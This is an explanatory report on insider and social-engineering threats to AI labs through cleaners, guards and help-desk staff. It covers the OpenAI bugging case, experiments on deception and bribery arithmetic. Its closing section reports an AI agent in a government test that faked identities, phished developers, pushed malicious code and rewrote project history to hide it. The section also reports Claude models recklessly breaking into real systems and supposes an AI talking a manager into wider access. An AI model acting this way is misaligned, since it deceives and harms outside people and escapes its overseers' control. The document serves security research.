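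Investigators say someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to research the recorder. The account shared several identifiers with his own. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes prompts about how to build a continuous audio recorder, start it when someone speaks, listen live and encrypt the memory card.

OpenAI said it used its own models to understand the device and trace it to an employee. It also said it had no indications that he had inappropriately accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The recorder's data were encrypted, so at first nobody could tell what it had captured. But the Justice Department said conversations in the room often covered unreleased research and product plans. Someone trying to steal algorithmic insights could have learned a lot there without opening any files.

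### What prosecutors have and haven't shown

The complaint did not explain what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings. Prosecutors gave more background in a memo asking the court to keep him in jail, which ABC News describes in *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). According to the memo, Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 this person wrote that the country needed him more than the US did, and Alfozan answered "100". Asked when he would leave OpenAI, he allegedly said he would wait until his stock vested.

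He also had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after his arrest, supposedly for parental leave. Investigators found a note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited in mid-September, that included finding an apartment and a job for his wife. His wife left on another flight, which the Saudi government allegedly paid for.

Much of this would fit an engineer planning to take a job in his home country. His lawyers said he habitually bought one-way tickets, citing 96 one-way bookings among the 138 airline bookings in his email since January 2021. They also gave the court 46 letters of support, some from former colleagues at Meta. He had been a permanent resident of the United States since 2020.

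Magistrate Judge Alex Tse at first sided with the prosecutors and on 19 October ordered Alfozan held without bail, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his entire bond. The judge asked whether it would do so even at $10 million and compared the offer to a blank cheque.

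Five weeks later, on 24 November, Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. The defence's motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets, and none to support speculation that he was an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which summarises CNBC's reporting. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reported that Alfozan was to pay half the bond himself and three long-term friends were to guarantee the rest.

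The next day, the Justice Department asked the court to revoke his release, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) gives the most detail about the evidence investigators now say they have. They reportedly found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, as well as AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. Many of the recordings may contain trade secrets, and at least one involved representatives of a foreign government. Focal News is a small local outlet, so these details need to be checked against the court record, though it quotes prosecutors as writing that he "recorded many meetings" he had no authority to attend.

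If the account of the recordings is right, the case that someone recorded secretly is stronger than it was in October. The account would not show that anyone else received the recordings or asked for them. It is still unclear whether this was espionage for a government, preparation for a new job or something else.

### Could a cleaner have done the same?

Alfozan was a product engineer with an account on the company's internal systems. He may not have worked on the models themselves, but he was a technical employee, not a cleaner or a contractor. His case is therefore evidence against concentrating on support staff and trusting technical hires.

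But planting a recorder takes no engineering skill once somebody has built it, and a support worker could have done it with less risk of standing out. A cleaner would have had a reason to be in the room, probably alone and after hours, and an audiovisual technician would have had a reason to be behind the television. Footage of a product engineer near an executive conference room looks odd, at least in hindsight, but investigators would have learned very little from footage of a cleaner with a cart there.

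The alleged planning would have been harder for most support staff, because someone without an internal account cannot use a company search tool to find out which executives are about to meet Saudi ministers. A caterer or technician might know the schedule for a meeting they have to prepare for, but they would know about far fewer meetings than someone who can search. An outside attacker could get around this by using one person to find the right meeting and another to enter the room.

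Someone who bugged a meeting room used to have to listen to many hours of conversation to find the useful parts. AI software can now transcribe and sort the recordings, so a recorder planted by someone with no knowledge of AI research is more valuable than before.

In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers respond to the case by calling for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Those controls would help with the alleged searches, but they wouldn't stop a recorder behind a television from capturing what people say in the room.

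### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the device. AsiaOne's story cites five people familiar with the matter, who said staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Employees took these concerns to top executives and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. These employees believed outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily.

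Their most specific complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository was dense and complicated, which may once have put off some attackers, but an AI agent can now search that much material quickly. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, although the company and one of the five people said it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

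OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and described its recent actions as the security programme "doing its job". One of AsiaOne's sources said a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August, before anyone found the recorder.

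The accounts of five unnamed people, some of whom may have left unhappy, can't establish how good OpenAI's security was. But OpenAI hasn't denied that the shared repository existed or that many staff could read it. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, made a similar criticism under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

None of the reported warnings was about cleaners or guards, but they matter for support staff because wide internal access makes every login more valuable. If any account with code access opens most of the company's projects, a help-desk agent who resets one engineer's password for an impostor gives the impostor access to far more than that engineer's own work. The damage from each case can therefore grow even if the insider rate stays the same.

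### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

The older of the two prosecutions also involves an engineer. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to develop software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. A federal grand jury indicted him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The details below come from the indictment, as described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, and the jury may not have accepted all of them.

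Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account over almost a year, starting in May 2022. The files covered the hardware in Google's data centres and the software that runs it, including the system that assigns work to the chips. Google had software to detect data leaving its network, which Ding allegedly avoided by copying text from the files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those.

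A few weeks after the first uploads, a young technology company in China offered to make him its chief technology officer. He spent about five months in China from late October 2022 and joined fundraising meetings for the company while there. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded his own AI company. According to one of its documents, "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

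A caterer or guard could hardly have carried out this theft. Ding had legitimate access to the files, knew which ones mattered and could plausibly promise to rebuild the system. His background would have made him useful to a competitor even without the files. Engineers are the more obvious risk for thefts that need this kind of knowledge. A comparison of rates per head would not show this unless it also accounted for what each group can steal.

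In December 2023, while Ding was in China, he allegedly let another Google employee scan his badge at the entrance to a Google building, so that he seemed to be working in the United States. Sumitomo Mitsui's later reform, which linked its door system to its computer logins, would not have caught this, because such a system registers only the badge and not who is carrying it. A guard who compared faces with badge photos might have noticed, if the guard had time to look and the standing to stop an engineer.

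Both prosecutions involve employees in technical jobs, but two cases are very weak evidence about relative risk. If outside workers made up half of the workforce, roughly as at Google, and were as likely as employees to be prosecuted, two cases would still both involve employees a quarter of the time. Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring, and they have more reason to pursue an engineer with hundreds of confidential files than a cleaner who photographed a whiteboard.

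### Incidents that ran through vendors

Outside companies appear more often when the count includes incidents that never led to a prosecution. One such incident is the reported unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos model, which may or may not be an insider case depending on the definition. The contractor in the group involved had a legitimate login for some purpose, but the data from the Mercor breach may have come from outside hackers working without an insider.

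Irregular, the firm that ran the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations, is even harder to classify. Nobody has accused its staff of stealing anything or helping an attacker. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that incidents at all three companies involved the same testing vendor.

If three labs had incidents through three unrelated vendors, that would be fairly good evidence that vendors in general are a weak point. If all three incidents involved the same vendor, they may have a single cause, and counting them as three would exaggerate how often vendors fail. But a shared vendor is a larger danger to the labs than three separate ones, because one mistake can expose all of them at once. A lab can't tell from its own records whether other labs had incidents through the same vendor, and the vendor,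 which knows who its clients are, has commercial reasons to keep quiet about a failure.

A breach can involve a vendor without any of the vendor's workers being to blame. Figures for breaches involving third parties count companies, and they can include stolen passwords, faulty software and badly configured test systems, none of which requires a dishonest or careless support worker.

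## How are support staff deceived, bribed or recruited?

An attacker who wants help from a cleaner, guard or help-desk agent can lie to them, pay them, threaten them, or get an accomplice hired to work beside them. Lying is the best-studied method, because researchers can send people into a building with a false story and count how often it works. Evidence on bribery, threats and planted workers comes almost entirely from detected cases, so it leaves out the attempts nobody noticed.

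### False errands

In the simplest deception, a stranger pretends to have an ordinary reason to be somewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that ways to reach a machine directly include impersonating people with legitimate access and posing as maintenance or service workers.

A lie like this can work on anyone, but it probably works well on service staff. A night cleaner or contract guard doesn't know most of the people who use the building, and letting in people who have locked themselves out may be part of the job. The person asking often has more status, too. A guard who wrongly turns away a senior researcher risks a complaint to the guard's employer, but may never hear about wrongly letting in a stranger. This reasoning is based on how the jobs work, and there is very little experimental evidence to test it.

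In the most relevant experiment, Trajce Dimkov, a security researcher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, lent laptops to 30 randomly chosen university staff, supposedly for a user survey. He asked them to keep the laptop chained to the desk, protect it with a password and lock the office whenever they left. Then he asked students to steal the laptops. They succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts, according to *Stealing for science* (2012), a press release from the university.

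Some students found the door unlocked. Others persuaded a cleaner or caretaker to let them into the room. Some of them posed as technicians, and some claimed they had left their own laptop in a supervisor's office and urgently needed it for an assignment. Dimkov's explanation was that people tend to try to be helpful.

A success rate of 50% per attempt understates the problem. There were 30 laptops and 30 successful thefts, so the students apparently got every laptop eventually, after two tries on average. Stopping half of all attempts offers little protection against an intruder who can come back next week, unless the failed attempt makes somebody suspicious.

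The experiment shows that students deceived some cleaners or caretakers, but not how often such attempts succeeded, because the press release doesn't break the thefts down by method or report how many cleaners refused. The experiment is also weak evidence about guards, because Dimkov had told the university's security staff about the tests in advance to keep the students out of jail.

Universities are also unusually easy to walk into. *Laptop theft* (Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel, 2010) combined penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) with theft records from two universities, where hundreds of outsiders pass through every day. The researchers concluded that cameras and access control played a limited role and that staff's awareness of security mattered most. An AI lab with guarded entrances should be better at keeping strangers out. Once someone is inside, perhaps on a contractor's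 badge, getting into a locked office may again depend on whether they can deceive the person with the key.

### Asking for the office key

Jan-Willem Bullée, also at Twente, tested a much blunter request. In his experiment, strangers visited university employees in their offices and asked them to hand over their office keys. The thesis abstract in the University of Twente's *Experimental social engineering* (2017) puts the number of employees at 162. (A news release from the University of Twente (2017) says almost 200, and gives 162 as the number in a separate telephone experiment.)

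Of the employees who had received no warning, 59% handed over the key. Bullée said that the visitors often got a whole set, including the keys to the person's home and car. Of the employees who had been warned about this kind of deception, 37% handed over the key. In *Telephone-Based Social Engineering Attacks*, Bullée described the warning as a leaflet and a subtle reminder.

The warning almost certainly helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain. In earlier results from 118 employees, the rates were 62.5% without a warning and 37% with one. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 8 to 43 percentage points. The benefit disappeared when more time passed between the warning and the visit, according to Bullée's own summary in *Psychological manipulation*, published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats.

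About half of the 31 people who played the attacker in those earlier visits also appealed to authority, which made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the popular idea that people give in mainly because someone sounds important, although a sample this small could miss a moderate effect. The result also may not apply to contract guards. The employees in the experiment had their own offices and little to fear from annoying a visitor, whereas a guard's job may depend on keeping the client happy.

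People are bad at predicting how they would react to such a request. In a survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands, only 3% said they would give their office key to a stranger. The survey and the visits may have involved different people, so they don't show that particular individuals misjudged themselves, but the gap between 3% in the survey and 59% in the visits is too large for that to explain. A lab would therefore learn very little by asking its receptionists or researchers whether they would fall for it.

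The experiment used electronic keys that are activated by a device. In *Physical location of smart key activators*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2018) found that how far an employee worked from one of these devices did not affect the likelihood of handing over a key. The researchers therefore concluded that installing more of the devices would not make the building safer. Women and men were about equally likely to hand over a key.

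Bullée's two other experiments involved no visit. In one, a stranger phoned employees, warned them that their computer was in danger and asked them to install some software, which was harmless. Of those who had received no information about scams, 40% installed it, compared with 17% of those who had. The caller in this experiment was offering help, whereas a help-desk agent has to decide whether people who claim to need help are who they say they are. None of Bullée's experiments measured how often agents get that decision wrong.

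In the other experiment, 593 employees received a phishing email, a message that tries to trick people into giving up personal details or passwords. When the email had a generic greeting, 19.3% gave the requested details, and adding the recipient's name raised this to 28.9%. Employees who had worked at the university for less than four years were more likely to respond, and the CREST summary identifies young, recently hired staff as the most vulnerable. If that is also true of support staff, high turnover would make a guard company or call centre easier to deceive, because more of its workers would be new. But length of service mattered only in the email experiment, and a university employee in their third year has been in the job much longer than many contract cleaners.

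### Leaving a USB drive to be found

An attacker can deceive someone without speaking to them. In April 2015, researchers dropped 297 USB drives around the University of Illinois, in car parks, corridors, classrooms, common areas and outdoors. The files on the drives contacted the researchers' server when someone opened them. *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, by Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues, reported that people opened files on 135 of the drives, or 45%. The first connection came within six minutes, and the median time to connection was 6.9 hours.

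Tischer and colleagues reported a success rate of 45% to 98%. The upper figure assumes that someone plugged in all 290 drives that disappeared, including those on which nobody opened a file. This conflicts with the study's other data, which list 36 returned drives as never connected to a computer. Excluding those drives lowers the maximum to about 86%, but the 45% figure is safer to use.

Most people seem to have meant well. Of the 62 who completed a survey, 68% said they wanted to return the drive and 18% that they were curious. Drives with a return address had the lowest rate, at 29%, probably because the finder could contact the owner without opening any files. Intriguing labels such as "confidential" made no significant difference. Even so, nearly half of the people who opened files on the drives with personal contents opened the holiday photos first, not the CV, the obvious place to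 look for contact details.

Helpfulness also explains why this could work on support staff. Cleaners often find lost property, and receptionists have to work out whose it is. But very few of the 62 people surveyed could have been support staff. Seven were university staff, whose jobs were not broken down, and nearly all the others were students.

People returned 54 drives to the researchers, and two thirds of those drives had never been connected. Of the people who returned them, 59% were administrative staff who handled lost property for their departments and 33% were IT staff. These figures don't give a rate for either group, because nobody knows how many drives each group received and kept or opened. They do suggest that a routine for handing in found objects can work, since a cleaner who has somewhere to take a lost drive doesn't need to open it to find the owner.

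### Are support staff easier to deceive?

The table shows how far each experiment involved support staff.

| Experiment | Size | Success rate | Support staff involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing laptops | 30 laptops, 60 attempts | 50% of attempts | Some cleaners or caretakers, without a separate rate; guards knew in advance |
| Asking for office keys | 162 employees | 59% without a warning, 37% with one | Employees with their own offices; jobs not broken down |
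| Phoning about software | 162 employees, according to the news release | 40% without information, 17% with it | Jobs not broken down |
| Dropping USB drives | 297 drives | At least 45% | At most a few of those surveyed |

None of these experiments compared support staff with researchers or engineers, so they can't show which group is easier to deceive. The 59% suggests that almost any workplace has plenty of people who will help a polite stranger. It isn't evidence that cleaners are gullible, because the people who gave away their keys were office workers.

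The groups may differ in how much access a mistake gives away. An office worker who hands over a key gives access to one room or a few, while a cleaner or guard may carry keys to a whole floor. An attacker would therefore prefer to target the cleaner even if both were equally easy to deceive.

All the experiments also took place at universities, where people are used to strangers and have little reason to expect a spy. Staff at a well-known AI lab may be more suspicious. But the thieves in Dimkov's experiments were students, and a professional could spend weeks preparing a better story.

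### What RAND's experts thought

For RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten remotely. The experts judged, yes or no, whether each attack method under discussion would be feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker. The researchers added up the answers and converted them to a scale from 1 to 5. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

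Workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat to algorithmic insights. RAND uses this term for attacks that work by influencing people, such as bribery, extortion, seduction and drawing out secrets in conversation. RAND classifies social engineering separately because its usual purpose is to obtain someone's login. The experts rated social engineering feasible even for OC1, the weakest attackers, because it relies more on the defender's human and procedural failures than on the attacker's technical skill.

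Ratings made in this way measure agreement. A score in the middle of the scale could mean that every expert was unsure, or that half were certain an attack would work and half were certain it wouldn't. A score near the top means that nearly everyone thought the attack was possible. It doesn't measure how often attackers try it or how often they succeed, so an attack that works one time in 50 could score as high as one that works every time.

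The choice of experts may also have affected the scores, since each person accounts for 5% of the answers. Three had expertise in human intelligence attacks, one in AI research and eight in security engineering or security leadership. RAND lists nobody with a background in running guard, cleaning or catering services. Some people from traditional cybersecurity doubted that the most advanced physical protections were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states.

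The ranking is also not specifically about support staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the human threat mainly with employees who reveal too much in casual conversation, at conferences or at social events, which describes researchers better than cleaners. The ratings are good evidence that specialists think a lab can't protect its insights by technical means alone, but they help very little in deciding whether to spend the next dollar on training guards or researchers.

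### How bribes compare with wages

Bribery needs no false story, because the worker knows the request is improper. The known prices are often small compared with what a lab could lose. Goren, the cleaner in the Israeli defence minister's home, asked for about $7,000, roughly four months' pay at Israel's minimum wage at the time. In the Coinbase case, the alleged price of $200 for one photograph was between a quarter and a half of a support agent's monthly wage. Wenheng Zhao, one of the US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for passing information to China, took nearly $15,000 in bribes over almost two years.

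Low wages probably increase the number of attackers who can afford to bribe someone. A lone professional hacker, OC2 on RAND's scale, could have afforded Goren's price, but the same sum would be far too little to tempt an engineer who is waiting for valuable stock to vest. That might take the budget of a criminal group or a state. A lab that underpays its cleaners may therefore be exposed to more attackers than its researchers' salaries would suggest.

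But low pay doesn't explain well who accepts an offer. If TaskUs is right that only two of its employees stole Coinbase's data, their colleagues in Indore did not, though they presumably earned similar wages. Some of them may never have received an offer. TaskUs also says that the criminals targeted Coinbase's own employees, who were presumably better paid.

Well-paid people betray secrets too, as Linwei Ding did at Google. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite two older cases involving American officials. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI agent, spied for Moscow for money, and Ana Montes, a Cuba analyst at the Pentagon's intelligence agency, was recruited for her political views. RAND also lists disgruntled employees who want revenge and people who do something improper "as a favor". A higher salary would not necessarily have stopped Montes or someone acting out of resentment.

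An employer can't outbid a determined attacker by raising pay. For a support agent who earns $600 a month, a 50% rise adds $300, which is less than the price of two photographs alleged in the Coinbase lawsuit. The rise would still give the agent a better job to lose, and might make them less resentful or less likely to be in debt.

### How many people an attacker can ask

An attacker needs only one worker to say yes, even if most would refuse. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on model weights, made this point about trusted employees in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Nevo doubted that the head of any leading lab could name 50 employees whom they were at least 98% sure would not steal the weights. Even if a lab had 50 employees who were each 98% likely to be trustworthy, the probability that all of them were would be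 about 36% (0.98^50), leaving a 64% chance of at least one leak.

The 98% is an assumption about how well an executive can know people, not a measured rate of dishonesty. The calculation also assumes that the employees are independent and that each gets the chance and the temptation. Nevo was talking about staff with full access to the weights, which a cleaner shouldn't have. But the same arithmetic applies to a large group of guards or help-desk agents if any one of them can provide what the attacker needs.

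What Nevo's calculation leaves out is that asking is risky. Suppose an attacker approaches workers one after another. Each worker accepts with probability *a*, reports the approach with probability *r*, and otherwise just says no and keeps quiet. If the attacker continues until someone accepts or someone reports, and a report ends the operation, then

probability of success = *a* ÷ (*a* + *r*)

Suppose an attacker offers a bribe to one worker after another until someone accepts or reports it. If 2% of workers would accept and 2% would report the offer, the attacker succeeds half the time. If 18% would report it, the attacker succeeds only 10% of the time, even though workers are just as likely to accept. Workers who refuse and say nothing don't affect these odds, because they delay the attacker only slightly.

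These percentages are invented, and a real attacker would choose targets carefully instead of working through a list. Reports also have to reach someone who acts on them, and Coinbase was slow to connect the ones it received. Still, the formula shows why a company of honest guards could be a weak defence if none of them would tell the client about a strange offer.

### Small favours and paid errands

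Coercion often starts with something that seems harmless. RAND describes a form of extortion in which an attacker talks someone into a minor breach and then threatens to report them for it. This would work well in service jobs, where small breaches are common, such as lending a badge to a colleague who forgot theirs or letting in a delivery driver without signing them in. A worker who expects instant dismissal for any mistake has a strong reason to keep cooperating, and a migrant worker who loses the job might also lose the right to stay in the country. A strict policy meant to prevent the first mistake can therefore give the blackmailer more leverage.

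An attacker may not need to ask anyone to breach security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe elicitation, in which someone steers an apparently innocent conversation towards the information they want. Their examples are about researchers discussing technical work, but support staff know other useful things, such as when the guards change shifts, which company repairs the doors and who has booked the boardroom. They have less reason than a researcher to think of this as secret. RAND also lists long romantic relationships among the methods intelligence services use, and those would give an attacker time to learn such details without appearing to ask.

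Russian and Iranian intelligence services, or people acting for them, recruit strangers through messaging apps such as Telegram to do small paid tasks, usually without meeting them. A task may be as minor as painting graffiti or photographing a building. Since 2024, Israeli authorities have charged dozens of people with working for Iranian handlers in this way. Some recruits started with minor tasks and then received more serious requests, including arson and violence.

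In Britain, Dylan Earl made contact over Telegram with people linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. He arranged an arson attack in March 2024 on a London warehouse that held goods for Ukraine, and other men set the fire. In October 2025 a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. Someone who hires through a chain like this risks very little if the police catch the people at the end of it, because they may not know which country they are working for.

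These recruits were useful mostly because they were in the right country and willing to do the job. A worker with a badge to an AI lab would be much more useful, and a request to photograph a corridor would look like just another errand. Goren had to find his own buyers on Telegram, but an intelligence service that already recruits there could find someone like him by advertising, or by searching professional networking sites for people who list a lab's guard or catering company as their employer.

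### Getting someone hired

An attacker who can't recruit a worker may be able to get its own person hired. RAND calls this candidate placement, in which an adversary trains people and helps them become strong candidates before they apply for a sensitive job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is costly but highly effective, and that an intelligence service that already has trained agents can use it on a larger scale.

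Most of that cost comes from preparing a qualified candidate. To place someone in a lab's research team, a service would need a person who can pass difficult technical interviews, which takes years of education and a convincing publication record. A cleaning or catering job requires far less preparation, and the lab may not interview the applicant because the contractor does the hiring. A contractor with high staff turnover will also have many more openings than a research team.

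Getting someone hired by a cleaning contractor is the cheaper route, but it has drawbacks for the attacker. The contractor decides where its staff work, so a new cleaner might spend a year in another client's office. Even at the right building, the planted worker has only a cleaner's access. That might be enough to hide a microphone, as the Australian officers did in East Timor, but not to copy a training codebase from a locked computer. Planting a worker makes most sense as part of an operation that already has people who can build the device and use what it collects.

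A well-funded attacker can also work through a company instead of an individual worker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this mostly from OC4 and OC5 attackers, who may set up false suppliers or contractors to gain access over time. They also describe adversaries who make a seemingly innocent investment or grant and later use it to force an organisation to cooperate. They are referring to investments in the lab itself, but a regional maintenance firm would be much cheaper to buy into than a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, and its new owner would attract far less attention. An owner who controls the staff rota could choose which technician goes to the lab, without having to bribe or deceive the technicians already working there.

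## What could an AI system add to the threat?

A human attacker can use AI to find out about support staff, write to them and phone them. An AI agent, a model that acts by itself through tools such as a web browser or an email account, might also approach someone without a person telling it to. Some experiments suggest that AI helps human attackers, though they didn't involve support staff. An unprompted approach to a lab's cleaner or guard is still hypothetical, but in July 2026 an agent tried to deceive software developers during a British government test.

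### AI-written emails, chatbots and voices

Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person. A language model can make it easier by writing emails based on what the target has posted online. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of participants rated emails that a model had written from public social media data, and a comparison group rated real phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The AI-written emails scored higher for realism on average (4.17 against 3.77), and participants didn't find them very suspicious.

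Across the 35 AI-written emails, people were less suspicious of those that seemed more personal (a rank correlation of −0.49) and those whose sender seemed more credible (−0.44). Part of this could be a halo effect, since a reader who is fooled by an email may rate it well on everything. The ratings also don't measure how many people would have clicked. But Bullée's phishing experiment measured employees' actual responses, and more of them responded when the email included their name. An email tailored to someone's job and hobbies would probably get even more responses.

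*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) is a randomised trial whose title states its main result. The researchers built 12 chatbots by combining four sets of instructions with three language models. They randomly assigned 502 participants to the chatbots, about 42 to each, which made it less likely that the most talkative people would be concentrated with the chatbots that pried most. The experiment is close to what RAND calls elicitation, but the participants were revealing facts about themselves in a study they had agreed to join. A guard might be more careful with an employer's shift times, or less careful if they don't seem secret.

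Phone calls are harder to study ethically. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), online participants listened to the openings of scam calls, some in AI-generated voices and some recorded by people. To avoid distressing anyone, the researchers explained beforehand that some voices were artificial and used clips that contained no request for information or money. This design can test whether people recognise an AI voice when they are listening for one, but not whether a help-desk agent in the middle of a shift would reset a password for an AI caller.

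All three studies concern ordinary users, so applying them to guards or help-desk agents takes some guesswork. They are also weaker evidence about compliance than the Twente experiments, in which people handed over real keys to human visitors.

### What cheap and patient approaches change

A lone professional hacker (OC2 on RAND's scale) is probably limited most by time. If it takes half a day to research one worker and write a convincing message, the hacker could approach about 60 people in six weeks of full-time work. With AI doing the research and writing, the hacker could approach every guard, caterer and support agent whose name they can find.

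AI also removes language barriers. Labs and their suppliers employ people in many countries, and a cleaner's first language may not be the one used in the office. An attacker who doesn't speak the cleaner's first language can now use AI to write to them in it fluently, without the clumsy grammar that used to give many scams away.

A human intelligence officer can keep up only a few long romances or friendships with targets at once. A model can carry on hundreds of friendly conversations for months and ask for a favour only when one of those people gets the right shift.

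Software can clone a person's voice from recordings. A cloned voice is probably less useful for deceiving a help desk than for deceiving someone who knows the person, such as a receptionist who talks to the same executive every morning. An agent at an outsourced help desk has usually never heard the voice of the researcher being impersonated, so any fluent, confident voice will do.

Cheap identities also change the arithmetic of recruitment. The formula for an attacker's chance of success, *a* ÷ (*a* + *r*), assumed that one report from a worker ends the operation. But if the attacker hides behind a different invented person each time, a report may cost only that one identity. If each report ends the whole operation with probability *q*, and there are enough workers to ask, then

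probability of success = *a* ÷ (*a* + *q* × *r*)

Suppose again that 2% of workers would accept an offer and 18% would report it. The attacker succeeds 10% of the time if every report ends the operation, and about 53% of the time if only one report in ten does. In the second case the operation lasts about 26 approaches on average, which is a lot of work for a human recruiter but little for a model. These numbers are invented, but *q*, the chance that a report ends the operation, was evidently low at Coinbase, which was slow to connect its cases.

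None of this removes the physical limits, since somebody still has to carry the recorder into the room.

### An AI agent that tried to deceive real people

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models, sometimes with the developers' protections removed. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

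In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, it looked up the developers' public profiles, opened several accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and used them to endorse its own code. It also emailed the developers under false names. When a GitHub user pointed out the malware, the agent rewrote the project history to remove the evidence, called the malicious code an accident, and timed more fake endorsements to look like independent feedback. AISI adds that the agent considered continuing under a new identity, the tactic that makes *q* low.

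A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But it wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the deception to the agent's continued search for ways to finish a hard task. In some runs, faulty instructions made it seem that no permitted solution existed, but agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI also hadn't told them to stay away from real people, because it hadn't thought this necessary. It is still unclear when the agent treated its situation as real and when it treated it as part of the exercise.

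AISI found unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's own review found six break-ins, or about one in 23,500 test runs. The gap is so large partly because AISI counted every unauthorised action in a small set of very permissive tests, while Anthropic counted intrusions into outside organisations across a huge number of tests that might have reached the internet. Neither rate is a good guide to how an agent doing ordinary work inside a lab would behave.

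### What recruiting a support worker would require

None of these incidents involved an AI system recruiting a lab's support worker, though the AISI case came closest. To recruit one, an agent would need a reason to involve a person, a way to reach them, and a way to know who has the right access. It would also need something to offer, even if only a convincing story, and the worker would have to go along with it.

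A model might deceive a lab's support staff without being hostile towards the lab. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had put them online. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. A model that made the same mistake about people might lie to a real help-desk worker as if the worker were part of the simulation.

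Such mistakes seem to be rare in Anthropic's records. After finding the fourth incident, which its first search had missed, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. Automated filters flagged 9.2 million of those transcripts and Claude itself reviewed them, so the scan could have missed something subtle. The scan also looked for signs of internet access, so it wouldn't necessarily catch a manipulative message to a colleague on an internal system.

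An agent could also go too far in pursuit of a legitimate task. Martin and Mercer suggest that an AI system might persuade a systems manager to widen its access by claiming that it can't do its work otherwise. They did not test this in an experiment, but the request could plausibly work, especially since the claim might be true.

Whether an AI system could contact a worker depends on the worker's job. Help-desk agents routinely answer messages from strangers, so a model with an internal account could contact them just as an employee would. Data labellers read what models write, but their job is to rate it, so they would also be rating any manipulative passage. Cleaners and guards are harder to reach, because an agent would need a phone number or a personal account. It wouldn't have to meet them in person, though, since Russian and Iranian handlers already recruit strangers over Telegram without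 meeting them.

Finding the right person may be harder than contacting them. The agent in the AISI test could identify people easily because open-source developers put their names on their work. A contract cleaner may not be named anywhere in connection with the lab. An agent that can search a company's calendars and directories would have much more information. Prosecutors say Alfozan used an internal AI tool in a similar way, to look up who would attend meetings.

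### Services through which AI agents hire people

An AI agent with money can pay people to do tasks. RentAHuman is a website that invites AI agents to post jobs, choose applicants and pay them after they send proof of the work. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles, which may include people who have never done a job through the site.

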